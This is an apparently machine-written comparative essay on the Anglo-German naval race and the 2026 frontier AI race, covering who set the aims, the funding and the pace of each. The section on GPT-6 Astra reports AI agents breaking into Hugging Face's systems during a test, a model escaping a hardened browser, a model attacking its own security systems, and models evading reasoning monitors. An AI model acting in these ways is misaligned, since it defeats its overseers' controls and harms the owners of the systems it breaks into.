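# State navies and commercial AI developers as the agents of a technology race

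## What are the two races, and what is the agent of a race?

Between 1898 and 1912, Germany and Great Britain competed to build battleships in what historians call the Anglo-German naval race. Since the early 2020s, a fairly small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, have competed to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Politicians and journalists often call this an arms race. The naval race is a standard example of an arms race, so people turn to it when they want to know how the AI race might go. But governments ran the naval race with public money to get weapons, while companies run most of the AI race, largely with private money, to get products they can sell.

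### The naval race

Germany moved first, in 1897, when Kaiser Wilhelm II put Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz in charge of the Imperial Naval Office, which planned and ordered the German fleet. A year later the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed the first of Tirpitz's Navy Laws, which set the fleet at 19 battleships. A second law in 1900 doubled that to 38. Tirpitz wanted two German capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones, according to the historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). That ratio would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and Tirpitz reasoned that the threat would push Britain to treat Germany as an equal abroad.

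Britain was slow to respond. By Bönker's account, British planners were at least as concerned with France and Russia as with Germany until well after 1906. Even the ship that came to define the race was prompted by other navies' plans. The Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, had learned that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning battleships armed only with heavy guns, and its professional head, Sir John Fisher, wanted Britain to build one first. HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in February 1906 and in service by December, carried ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side, while other battleships could fire four. Steam turbines drove the ship at almost 21 knots, compared with a typical 15 to 18. Abbatiello (2016), in *Dreadnought, HMS*, writes that Fisher had made all other battleships obsolete at once. These included Britain's own large stock, and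 critics have faulted Fisher for this ever since. By 1914 every major navy measured its strength in "dreadnoughts", as ships of the new type came to be called, and in battlecruisers, which gave up some guns and armour for speed.

Tirpitz adopted the dreadnought at once. The Navy Law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and the law of 1908 raised the rate to four a year for the next four years. This alarmed British ministers, who also suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than its laws specified. In 1909, with the opposition chanting "We want eight and we won't wait", the Liberal government agreed to start four dreadnoughts in the coming financial year and to add four more if they proved necessary, and it built all eight.

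Abbatiello counts 29 British dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17 when war broke out in 1914. Bönker includes ships still under construction and gets 45 to 26. On either count Germany had a little under three-fifths of the British strength, short of the two-thirds that Tirpitz wanted. Bönker thinks the race was decided almost as soon as it began, and that it did not cause the decision for war, though it did much to sour relations beforehand.

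### Frontier AI in December 2026

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. A model here is a program that has learned from huge amounts of data to do things such as write, answer questions and produce computer code. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (which makes Gemini). Several other American firms, including xAI, Meta and Amazon, also train models. Gul writes that nearly all notable American models have come from venture-backed companies or big technology firms.

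China has more developers, and their origins are more unusual. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) maintain families of models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined them in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

Chinese models seem to trail American ones by some months, though Gul notes that much of the commentary is about whether to count the gap in weeks or months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months. According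 to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a report from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, found a gap of four months for Chinese open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained program for others to run. Epoch AI also finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, though that comparison is by type of release, not by country.

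All these companies sell mostly civilian products: chatbot subscriptions, tools for programmers, and metered access for businesses that want to build a model into their own products. ByteDance sells a video generator whose quality frightened Hollywood. Gul also uses commercial evidence to show that a newcomer, the manufacturer Xiaomi, has arrived. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models.

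### Arms races and commercial races

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". On this definition, each side must set its armaments in response to the other's, so a state that enlarges its forces to help an industry or reduce unemployment is not in a race. Huntington gave the American naval expansion of the 1880s and 1890s as an example of growth without a race.

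A race depends on what each side believes about the other, and those beliefs may be wrong. Huntington gives the example of four additional dreadnoughts that the British government authorised in 1909 because it suspected that Germany was exceeding its announced programme. Later evidence showed that the fear was groundless.

The strategy scholar Colin Gray loosened the definition in a 1971 article, whose opening appears in Perlego's *The Arms Race*. He pointed out that groups other than states can also have arms races, as when the Ulster Volunteers and the Irish Volunteers armed against each other between 1910 and 1914. He also doubted that anyone can cleanly separate arming for foreign reasons from arming for domestic ones, and added that a rival can hardly ignore a build-up just because its motives seem domestic. The scare of 1909 is a good example. It arose partly because Britain's naval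 attaché in Berlin told London in autumn 1908 that Germany had one more battleship under way than its programme allowed. The ship was early because a private shipbuilder, Schichau, wanted the following year's contract ahead of time to keep its Danzig workforce employed.

The Anglo-German naval race is the fifth of the 13 arms races since 1840 that Huntington listed. In the foreword to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023), Phillip Karber still calls it "one of the most notable arms races in history". Skold analyses it partly with ideas from books on business strategy, so the borrowing between navies and companies goes in both directions. Bönker thinks it misleading to treat this race as the first or the prototype of its kind, and many historians of the Royal Navy now doubt that Germany was as central to British policy as is usually said. Any lessons for AI from the naval race are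 therefore based on a case that specialists still argue about.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington says the AI contest does not fit the definition. Lewis traces the idea of an arms race to the naval rivalry of the late nineteenth century and objects to applying it to AI because most AI is created by dozens of profit-seeking private firms, rather than by two states stockpiling weapons. Lewis would measure success by revenue and market share. This is a good description of a commercial race, in which firms compete to develop and sell a product first or best. Lewis's further claim that AI is not a weapon at all is open to dispute.

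Still, in both kinds of race, the target depends on what rivals do. A company that wants the best model on the market must aim higher whenever a rival releases a better one, much as the Admiralty had to aim higher with each German Navy Law. The two kinds of race can also run at the same time. Lewis accepts that the American and Chinese governments are competing over technology and that both have plans to strengthen their own, but insists that this competition involves far more than building arms.

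Two more terms describe what the competitors build. A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. The steam turbine was dual-use because it drove ocean liners as well as warships, but a finished dreadnought was useful only for war and the threat of war. A general-purpose technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the usual example. No one expected battleships to become a general-purpose technology, but many economists expect AI to be one.

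### The four powers of an agent

It is natural to say that states were the agents of the naval race and that companies are the agents of the AI race. This is roughly right, but it treats "the state" and "the company" as single actors. Being the agent of a race involves at least four separate powers:

- setting the aim, which means deciding what to build and what it is for;
- paying for it;
- deciding the pace, which means how many, how soon, and whether to stop;
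- controlling the finished product, which means deciding who may use it and how.

One body may hold all four, but it need not.

The Admiralty set the aim for the four additional dreadnoughts of 1909. It wanted more ships of this type to stay ahead of Germany, and in December 1908 it asked for at least six. The Cabinet decided the pace. David Lloyd George, who ran the Treasury, and Winston Churchill, then President of the Board of Trade, fought the request because the money would come at the expense of social reform. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, settled the dispute with a compromise of four ships now and four more later if needed. Taxpayers paid for the ships through Parliament. The House of Lords rejected the budget that contained the money in November 1909, and the budget passed only in April 1910, after a general election. The Royal Navy controlled the ships once they were finished.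 Private firms built many of the dreadnoughts, but they built them to the Admiralty's order and could not sell them to anyone else.

So even here different bodies held the powers. But they all belonged to the same state, and a Cabinet with Parliament's support could have cancelled the ship. The powers could also move between bodies. Tirpitz wrote the German programme into law years ahead so that the navy would not have to bargain with the Reichstag over each ship. In effect, this shifted much of the control over pace from the Reichstag, which voted the money, to the body that had set the aim.

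Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that it caused some anxiety in Silicon Valley in July 2026. Moonshot set the aim. Investors fund a start-up's models and hope to get their money back from customers, and no parliament votes on the funding. Moonshot partly controls the pace, since it chooses when to train and when to release. But training needs advanced chips, and the United States restricts their export to China. Ahmed names those export controls among the pressures that may leave Chinese models further behind. A foreign government therefore influences the pace of a company that it neither owns nor funds.

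Kimi K3 differs most from a battleship in who controls the finished product. A model's weights are the numbers that its training produced, and whoever has a copy of them can run the model. American frontier developers mostly keep theirs on their own computers and sell access, so they can cut off a customer or withdraw a model altogether. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. According to Shen, the model has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, called parameters, so not everyone has the hardware to run it. But any company, university or government that does can run and alter a copy without asking Moonshot. If Beijing ordered Moonshot to stop work, that might well end the next model, but it would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 already on other people's machines.

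## Who decided what battleships were built, and who built them?

A British battleship began as a request from the Sea Lords, the naval officers on the board that ran the Admiralty. Ministers then argued about the number, Parliament voted the money, and the Admiralty drew the plans. Builders became involved only after that. The German navy asked for a whole fleet at once and got it written into law. But in both countries private firms did most of the construction work, and some historians think this gave them influence.

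### A British order

The Sea Lords based the number of ships they wanted largely on how many Germany had. Under Reginald McKenna, who became First Lord in 1908, the Admiralty aimed to have 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany. The First Lord was a politician in the Cabinet and had to win over the other ministers. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis, in *Armaments Firms, the State Procurement System, and the Naval Industrial Complex* (2011), cite some of the papers for the 1914–15 programme. The Sea Lords sent a memorandum on battleships to Winston Churchill, by then First Lord, on 18 December 1913. Two weeks later Churchill had a draft of the naval estimates, the navy's yearly spending plan, with an explanation of why they had risen since 1910. The reasons given were that ships had become bigger and faster, the navy was paying for oil fuel, aircraft and wireless, wages and prices had gone up, and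 work from earlier programmes was running late.

Once the Cabinet had agreed on a figure, the government put the estimates to the House of Commons for a vote.

The Admiralty designed the battleships, and private yards bid to build them to its plans rather than offering designs of their own. Guns were more of a joint effort. In 1905 the government's director of contracts reported that the design of the new naval guns had come out of "considerable collaboration" between his department and the two biggest arms firms, Armstrong and Vickers. Firms also submitted drawings of gun mountings, the heavy machinery that carried and aimed the guns, for the Admiralty's approval.

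Firms then submitted tenders, or competing bids. Only firms on an official list could bid for guns and munitions, and the order normally went to whoever offered the lowest price and the quickest delivery. Until 1909 the War Office, which ran the army, handled these contracts for the navy as well. The buyer could also limit which parts of a ship a firm could bid for. When the Admiralty invited tenders for three new dreadnoughts in autumn 1906, it asked the Glasgow company Beardmore, which had just finished an expensive naval yard on the Clyde, to price only the hulls. One of Beardmore's directors, the Marquess of Graham, wrote privately to the First Lord about how much the company had spent on the yard. The Admiralty then let Beardmore bid for the engines too, but gave it no firm contracts for engines or heavy guns until orders surged after 1909.

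The alternative to a private yard was a state-owned Royal Dockyard, but even there most of the money went to contractors. Hansard (1906), the official record of Parliament, records the Admiralty's estimate for a battleship it planned to build at Devonport dockyard. Dockyard labour would make up about 15 per cent of the cost, and the other 85 per cent would go on contract work, including the guns, armour, engines and boilers.

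By building some ships itself, the Admiralty at least learned what a hull ought to cost. Another answer in Hansard lists hull costs for three classes of ship from before the dreadnought. For battleships of the King Edward VII class, private yards averaged about £901,000 and the dockyards about £889,000. Private yards were cheaper on the Monmouth class of cruisers, at £411,000 against £420,000. On the Devonshire class, the one dockyard ship cost £451,000, against a private average of £495,000. Neither kind of yard was reliably cheaper, so a private builder that asked for much more than its rivals would have had trouble explaining why.

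### A German order

Germany's Navy Law of 1898 fixed the size of the fleet and the age at which the navy would replace each ship, which was 25 years for a battleship. When a ship reached that age, the navy could claim a new one, which could be much larger. The law of 1908 lowered the age to 20 years. The fleet stayed the same size on paper, but the navy could now replace old battleships sooner, and it replaced them with dreadnoughts. The Reichstag still voted a naval budget every year and often complained about prices.

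Tirpitz never commanded the fleet, but *The Origins of German Seapower* (Weir, 1982) argues that by choosing which ships to build, he in effect dictated strategy to the officers who would have to fight with them, without their agreement. He put nearly everything into battleships and regarded submarines as a minor defensive weapon.

The Imperial Naval Office ordered ships from three state yards, at Kiel, Wilhelmshaven and Danzig, and from private yards. Only firms on its Suppliers List could work on naval ships, even as subcontractors. To get on the list, a firm had to apply formally, let officials inspect its plant, workforce and finances, and supply samples for testing at its own expense. The navy removed firms whose quality later slipped. Every yard with a naval contract had a resident inspector. Private yards had to send all their letters to the Imperial Naval Office through this inspector,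 who added comments before passing them on.

By the end of the period, six private yards had permission to build large warships. They bid against each other, and the lowest bid normally won. But Michael Epkenhans (2004), a historian of the German navy, shows that Tirpitz's office set this rule aside whenever it suited the navy. In 1898 the steel and arms company Krupp made the lowest bid for a battleship through its Germania yard in Kiel. The navy gave the order to Blohm & Voss in Hamburg instead, because it wanted to keep that yard, with its floating dock and repair shops, able to build warships. Blohm & Voss later had the most experience with battlecruisers, but the navy gave the *Lützow* to Schichau in Danzig to prevent Blohm & Voss from having a monopoly and to support industry in the isolated east.

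Kaiser Wilhelm II occasionally overruled everyone else. In 1911 Tirpitz wanted to put the battlecruiser *Derfflinger* out to tender to keep the price down, but Wilhelm ordered that Blohm & Voss get the contract.

### Money and building time

Lloyd-Jones and Lewis reproduce figures from Churchill's papers for the money that each country provided for new warships:

| Financial year | Britain (£ million) | Germany (£ million) |
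|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| 1907–08 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| 1908–09 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| 1909–10 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| 1910–11 | 14.8 | 11.4 |
| 1911–12 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| 1912–13 | 16.2 | 11.5 |
| 1913–14 | 16.1 | 11.0 |
| Total | 101.1 | 73.9 |

The printed total for Germany is £74.6 million, but the yearly figures add up to £73.9 million. Churchill compiled the figures while making the case for his own estimates, so he had a reason to make German spending look large, but the pattern is still clear enough. British spending fell for two years after 1906 while German spending began to climb, and in 1908–09 and 1909–10 Germany provided more than nine-tenths as much as Britain. Britain's lead then widened, and German spending levelled off. Governments made all of these decisions. In Germany, according to Weir, the head of the treasury and the chancellor, who wanted money for the army, cut Tirpitz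 from four capital ships a year to two in 1912.

The Sea Lords' memorandum of December 1913 put the time needed to build a dreadnought at 27 months in Britain and 36 in Germany. The Kaiser kept pressing for faster construction. According to Epkenhans, Tirpitz explained in February 1911 that British yards had plenty of other orders, from home and abroad, and so wanted to clear their slipways for the next ship, while German yards had empty slipways and no reason to hurry. To speed them up, Tirpitz would have had to guarantee them more orders, but there were only enough ships to do that for three yards at most, and the rest would have had to give up.

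By 1914 Britain had received 21 of the 35 dreadnoughts approved since 1906–07. Some of this gap was due to the time it takes to build a battleship, but the yards were also overloaded. In 1912 Rear Admiral Troubridge, chief of the Admiralty's war staff, warned that Britain could not complete its programme, mainly for lack of gun mountings, unless the yards built only for the Royal Navy or the navy bought the ships they were building for foreign customers.

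### How much of the work was private

The two governments in this race built rather little of either fleet themselves. This is the main reason to doubt the usual contrast between state-run navies and company-run AI.

The shift to private firms was clearest in naval guns and munitions. In 1909–10, Britain's state ordnance factories received £1.3 million of the navy's orders and private firms received £0.9 million, or 40.9 per cent. As the race sped up, nearly all the extra work went to private firms. By 1913–14 their orders had risen almost sixfold, to £5.2 million, or 77.6 per cent of the total, while the state factories' orders had grown only to £1.5 million.

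Hansard (1927) records Admiralty figures for how shipbuilding and repair work was divided between the navy's dockyards and private firms in 1913. The navy spent £9.33 million in its dockyards and paid private firms £8.72 million for comparable work, which makes the private share 48 per cent. But the dockyard figure includes £5.75 million for materials, machinery, gun mountings and other items bought from contractors. If this money is counted as private, firms received £14.47 million out of £18.05 million, or about 80 per cent.

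The German share was at least as high. Epkenhans says in *Grundprobleme des Verhältnisses von Staat, Militär und Rüstungsindustrie in Deutschland, 1871–1933* (2003) that before 1898 the navy divided its shipbuilding about equally between state and private yards. In the last years before the war, private yards were building nearly 90 per cent of its warships. Weir lists 13 battleships for 1909 to 1918, including two that were never finished, and private yards had 11 of the 13. Whichever yard built the ship, its armour and heavy guns, which made up almost 60 per cent of the cost, came from Krupp and its partner in armour, the Dillingen steelworks.

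Shipbuilding in general had not become an arms industry, even on the Clyde, the most important private centre of British warship building. Peebles (1986) calculates in *Warshipbuilding on the Clyde, 1889-1939* that Clyde firms won 44.56 per cent of the tonnage that the Admiralty put out to contract between 1889 and 1914. But warships never made up more than 14.5 per cent of the tonnage launched on the river in any year from 1889 to 1913, and no more than seven firms were building them at any one time. These firms included some of the best on the river, however, and naval work was the most profitable part of their business. By 1914 arms manufacturers owned the three biggest yards.

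### Armstrong, Vickers and the Coventry Ordnance Works

Armstrong and Vickers dominated the supply of heavy naval guns and mountings in Britain. Armstrong had its main yard on the Tyne, and Vickers had a yard at Barrow and steelworks in Sheffield. Both could build a ship and make its armour and guns. Around 1905 each won orders for more than 200 guns, worth about £750,000.

Three other shipbuilders, John Brown, Cammell Laird and Fairfield, wanted a share of the heavy armament business. In 1905 they jointly took over a smaller gunmaker and renamed it the Coventry Ordnance Works. Brown held half the shares and the others a quarter each. They planned a factory that could make the heavy guns and mountings for one battleship a year.

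The Admiralty did not particularly want a third supplier. In 1906 it tried to keep its gun contracts with Armstrong and Vickers, but the War Office contracts department objected that any capable firm should be free to compete. The Treasury settled the dispute by deciding that the navy must invite Coventry to bid whenever it ordered guns from private firms, because competition would be cheaper and would safeguard supplies in an emergency. Even so, Coventry got no Admiralty orders for heavy mountings until 1909. In January of that year its directors complained that the lack of orders had also spoiled their chances of a large Italian contract, because foreign buyers wanted to see that a firm's own navy trusted it.

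That year the company hired Rear Admiral Reginald Bacon as managing director, replacing H. H. Mulliner, who had been warning the government about German gun-making. Bacon had helped design HMS *Dreadnought*, captained it, and then become Director of Naval Ordnance. When Charles Ellis, who represented Brown on the board, complained that the Admiralty was delaying approval of the company's drawings for 12-inch gun mountings, he was sure that Bacon would resolve the problem. The Admiralty approved several of the drawings within a month.

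Coventry's naval order book grew from £428,000 in January 1910 to £1.12 million two years later. In November 1910 Bacon reported that about 90 per cent of the machines were busy and that there was a large night shift. Yet the company lost £59,900 in 1910 and £187,200 in 1911. In 1912 its banks cut its overdraft limit from £200,000 to £50,000, and its three owners had to lend it another £150,000. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis blame inefficient production, and also say that Bacon had little business sense and an authoritarian manner that annoyed the other managers.

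Other firms also hired naval officers. Armstrong recruited Admiral Sir Charles Ottley, who had been head of naval intelligence and then secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on strategy. Vickers had Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who had tested guns at the state arsenal in Woolwich. Fisher grumbled about Bacon's move, telling McKenna that "it's very unpleasant our officers being seduced".

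### Patents, turbines and foreign customers

The firms also did business with companies in rival countries. Modern armour depended on two patented ways of hardening steel, the Harvey process and an improved one from Krupp. In 1900 Vickers, Cammell and Brown set up the Harvey United Steel Company to manage the British rights to both. A year later they joined Armstrong in a syndicate to secure nickel, which Krupp's process needed and only a French company, Le Nickel, could supply. British firms were therefore using a German process to armour ships meant to counter Germany's. The patent pool shared the rights among companies that were supposed to bid against each other, which is unlikely to have encouraged them to undercut one another on armour.

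Technology also passed from Britain to Germany. Germany had no turbine as good as the one made by the British company Parsons. Tirpitz preferred to leave such inventions to private industry, and Weir thinks German firms wasted their efforts on too many rival designs. So Parsons turbines, made by the company's German subsidiary, drove two of the four König-class battleships, which Germany began in 1911.

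Builders could also sell whole battleships abroad. Armstrong and Vickers each built a dreadnought for Brazil, and Vickers built the battlecruiser *Kongō* for Japan. Such orders kept the yards and their skilled workers busy when the Admiralty was buying less, but after 1909 they competed with the Royal Navy for slipways and gun mountings. Tirpitz wanted the same kind of trade for Germany, and said in 1899 that German yards should build a third more ships than the country needed and sell the surplus to Scandinavia, Russia and parts of Asia. They never managed it, because British yards were cheaper and faster. Exports fell from 15.2 per cent of German merchant shipbuilding in 1898 to 7.6 per cent in 1913. Some foreign navies did order warships in Germany, but Weir found that until the war the Imperial Naval Office had no control over these orders and received only a copy of the designs.

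### Sole buyer or naval-industrial complex?

In a monopsony, a market with only one buyer, the buyer can usually dictate terms. A firm that makes 12-inch naval guns has no civilian customers for them. Dawson of Vickers complained about this dependence on one buyer after the South African War of 1899–1902. The company had spent heavily on new works to meet wartime demand, and then the government gave it "practically no further orders". Army orders to private firms fell from £11.6 million in 1900–01 to £1.6 million in 1904–05, and the state gave orders to its own factories first.

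Lloyd-Jones and Lewis think this picture is too simple. They borrow the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's idea of countervailing power, in which the weaker side of a market organises itself until it can stand up to the stronger. The firms did this through retired admirals, friendly politicians and joint companies. They argue that this created a "naval industrial complex", a group of officials and favoured contractors who worked closely together and shared interests. *The Economist* was already worried in 1911 that ministers were losing control of naval spending to Admiralty officials, and that contractors were gaining influence alongside those officials.

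The Admiralty and its main suppliers were close, but the article's examples concern who got a contract or how soon the Admiralty approved a drawing. None shows a firm getting a battleship added to the programme. The firms often lost out even on contracts, as Beardmore did in 1906. The article also rejects the charge of profiteering. Net profits roughly trebled at Vickers and doubled at Armstrong between 1908 and 1913, but Coventry lost money throughout the years of rising orders, and Peebles calls the last years before the war a "profitless boom" for the Clyde warship builders.

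In Germany the navy had even more power over the shipyards. Tirpitz let two more yards build battleships, in 1904 and 1908, partly to stop the existing ones from forming a cartel. When merchant orders collapsed after 1907, the yards undercut each other so badly that warship prices fell below cost, which surprised even the Imperial Naval Office. By 1912 Blohm & Voss was the only warship yard still paying a dividend. Hiring retired officers did not help the yards much. Admiral von Ahlefeld had been one of Tirpitz's closest colleagues before he joined the Weser yard in Bremen, but the navy turned down his requests as often as anyone else's. At most, his contacts got him an official who told him what his rivals had bid, and Weser then had to match the lowest price to get a small cruiser. The yards finally formed their cartel shortly before the war.

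Krupp was in a much stronger position than the shipyards. It controlled German armour through its alliance with Dillingen, and it depended less on the navy because arms made up only about 40 per cent of its sales even in 1914. In 1899 it charged the German navy 2,320 marks a ton for armour that it offered to the United States Navy for 2,192. A Reichstag committee reported in 1901 that the monopoly was costing the navy three million marks a year, and it recommended a state armour works, according to the New Zealand Times' *Naval Armour Plates* (1901). When Tirpitz fought Krupp over prices in spring 1900, the head of the firm went to the Kaiser. Weir writes that Tirpitz's staff were afraid he would do so again if they raised the subject.

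Yet the price of armour came down. In 1901 Krupp accepted 1,900 marks in return for a longer contract. Tirpitz also used the prospect of a battleship order for Krupp's shipyard to make the company apply the cut to plates the navy had already ordered. In 1906 the American company Midvale cut its price to 1,450 marks, and the German navy asked for samples. The navy also encouraged another German steelmaker, Thyssen, to start making armour. By early 1909 Krupp and Dillingen had come down to 1,550 marks. Thyssen would make armour only if the navy promised it at least a third of all armour orders for ten years, so the navy stayed with Krupp. By then Tirpitz was defending the monopoly in the Reichstag and taking credit for a 30 per cent fall in prices over seven years, as the New Zealand Herald's *Cost of German Ships* (1909) reported. Weir gives more of the credit to American competition. Although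 the navy was the only customer in Germany, it did not have enough leverage over Krupp until a foreign seller competed.

Epkenhans finds that the German government drew up its naval programmes independently of the firms and their lobbyists, and used them mainly to win support for plans it already had. A campaign in 1905–06 to build more than three large ships a year failed, even though the shipyards joined it. Some contemporaries thought industry had more influence. Vice-Admiral Paul Behncke, a successor of Tirpitz, wrote in his diary in September 1918 that people said Tirpitz had been in the hands of big industry.

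### Which powers the firms held

On this evidence, governments rather than firms decided whether to have battle fleets, how large they should be and whom they were for. The firms affected what kind of battleship was possible, because the navies depended on them for armour, turbines and much of the work on guns. Krupp, Parsons and Vickers could offer better components, but the navies decided whether to build ships around them.

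Shipbuilding firms paid for much of the capacity to build battleships, though not for the ships themselves, and took the risk that orders would stop. By early 1911, Armstrong had spent £500,000 on clearing a site for a new naval yard. In Germany, the number of slipways more than 200 metres long rose from three in 1899 to 20 in 1913, after Tirpitz had urged the yards to expand and promised them a great future. He later blamed them for speculating on more orders than were likely to come.

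The government that ordered a battleship controlled it once it was finished. Builders could choose among customers by taking foreign orders, but they had no say in what a customer did with its ship. In August 1914, Britain seized two battleships that its yards had built for Turkey.

The only power the firms partly held was over the pace of building, mostly because they were weak. Tirpitz could not let a big yard fail, since that would have caused a public outcry and raised awkward questions about a fleet that was supposed to be good for German shipping. In 1908 his deputy Eduard von Capelle personally assured a banker that the struggling Howaldt yard had a good chance of a battleship order, which saved the yard from collapse. A similar concern led to the early Schichau order that helped set off the British scare of 1909. The director of the state yard in Danzig had warned that mass dismissals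 at Schichau would unsettle his own workers. When Churchill proposed in 1913 that both countries stop building battleships for a year, Tirpitz refused mainly because he feared for the Navy Law, though Epkenhans finds that the need to keep the shipyards in work was also an important reason.

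## Who decides how fast frontier AI is built?

OpenAI decided to build GPT-6 Astra without a government order and released it on 3 September 2026, calling it the most capable model it had ever deployed broadly. Someone at OpenAI made the final decision at nearly every stage, whereas a minister or naval official made the final decision at nearly every stage of a battleship's planning, contracting, construction and trials.

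### From computing power to launch

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, so a developer must arrange for them long before it knows how good the model will be. OpenAI rents most of its computing power, and in October 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of it from Microsoft alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. Executives and directors approve these contracts. Local authorities can delay a data centre, but no legislature votes on the spending, whereas the House of Commons voted on the money for battleships.

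In the United States, a developer needs no licence to start training a model. A company that wants to sell in the European Union must notify the European Commission when a model's training uses more than a set amount of computing, but it does not need the Commission's permission.

The known interruptions to Astra's training were OpenAI's own decisions. They came after AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it tightened its networks and monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work but held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted a large run on 28 August and was still holding back some small experiments on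 1 September.

OpenAI also wrote the safety rules that Astra had to satisfy. Its Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous ability, and Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. In one assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

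At this level the framework requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. Another test tempted the models to attack the security systems around them instead of doing a very hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release.

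OpenAI monitors the reasoning that its models write out as they work. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI wrote that it took the trend seriously, but it did not treat the result as a reason to hold the model back.

The German navy kept a resident inspector in every private yard that built for it. OpenAI used outside testers as well as its own staff, but in these two accounts it doesn't mention needing approval from anyone outside the company.

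OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers kept access to its strongest hacking abilities.

### What Washington can hold up

Government officials may have had a say in Astra's release, even though OpenAI said nothing about the government. In June 2026, the American government intervened in two launches within a month.

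Anthropic had just released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when the Commerce Department restricted their export and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI had announced hours earlier that it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration approved, as the administration had requested. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI accepted the restriction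 as a temporary step and said it should not become the normal way to release a model.

President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month on the review of new models. The law firm Pillsbury explains that, under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by another law firm, Taft, quotes a passage stating that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

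It is hard to tell how the reviews work in practice. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, a week after Astra's launch, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether a company that volunteers for review could have refused. I suspect refusing is difficult, because the same government had just forced Anthropic to take two products off the market.

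The White House also wants American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British government's own testing body, the AI Security Institute, tests them. Stan (2026) reported this in September in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

All of these measures apply to models that a company has already trained or nearly finished training. None of them specifies what a company should build or when it should start, whereas the Admiralty decided both before looking for a builder.

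### Who controls the companies

Executives make most of the decisions about pace, so it matters who can dismiss them. At Anthropic the answer is unusually complicated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
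| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

Only the A and N shares carry a right to profits. The trust is a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They choose most of the board, which can replace the chief executive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty.

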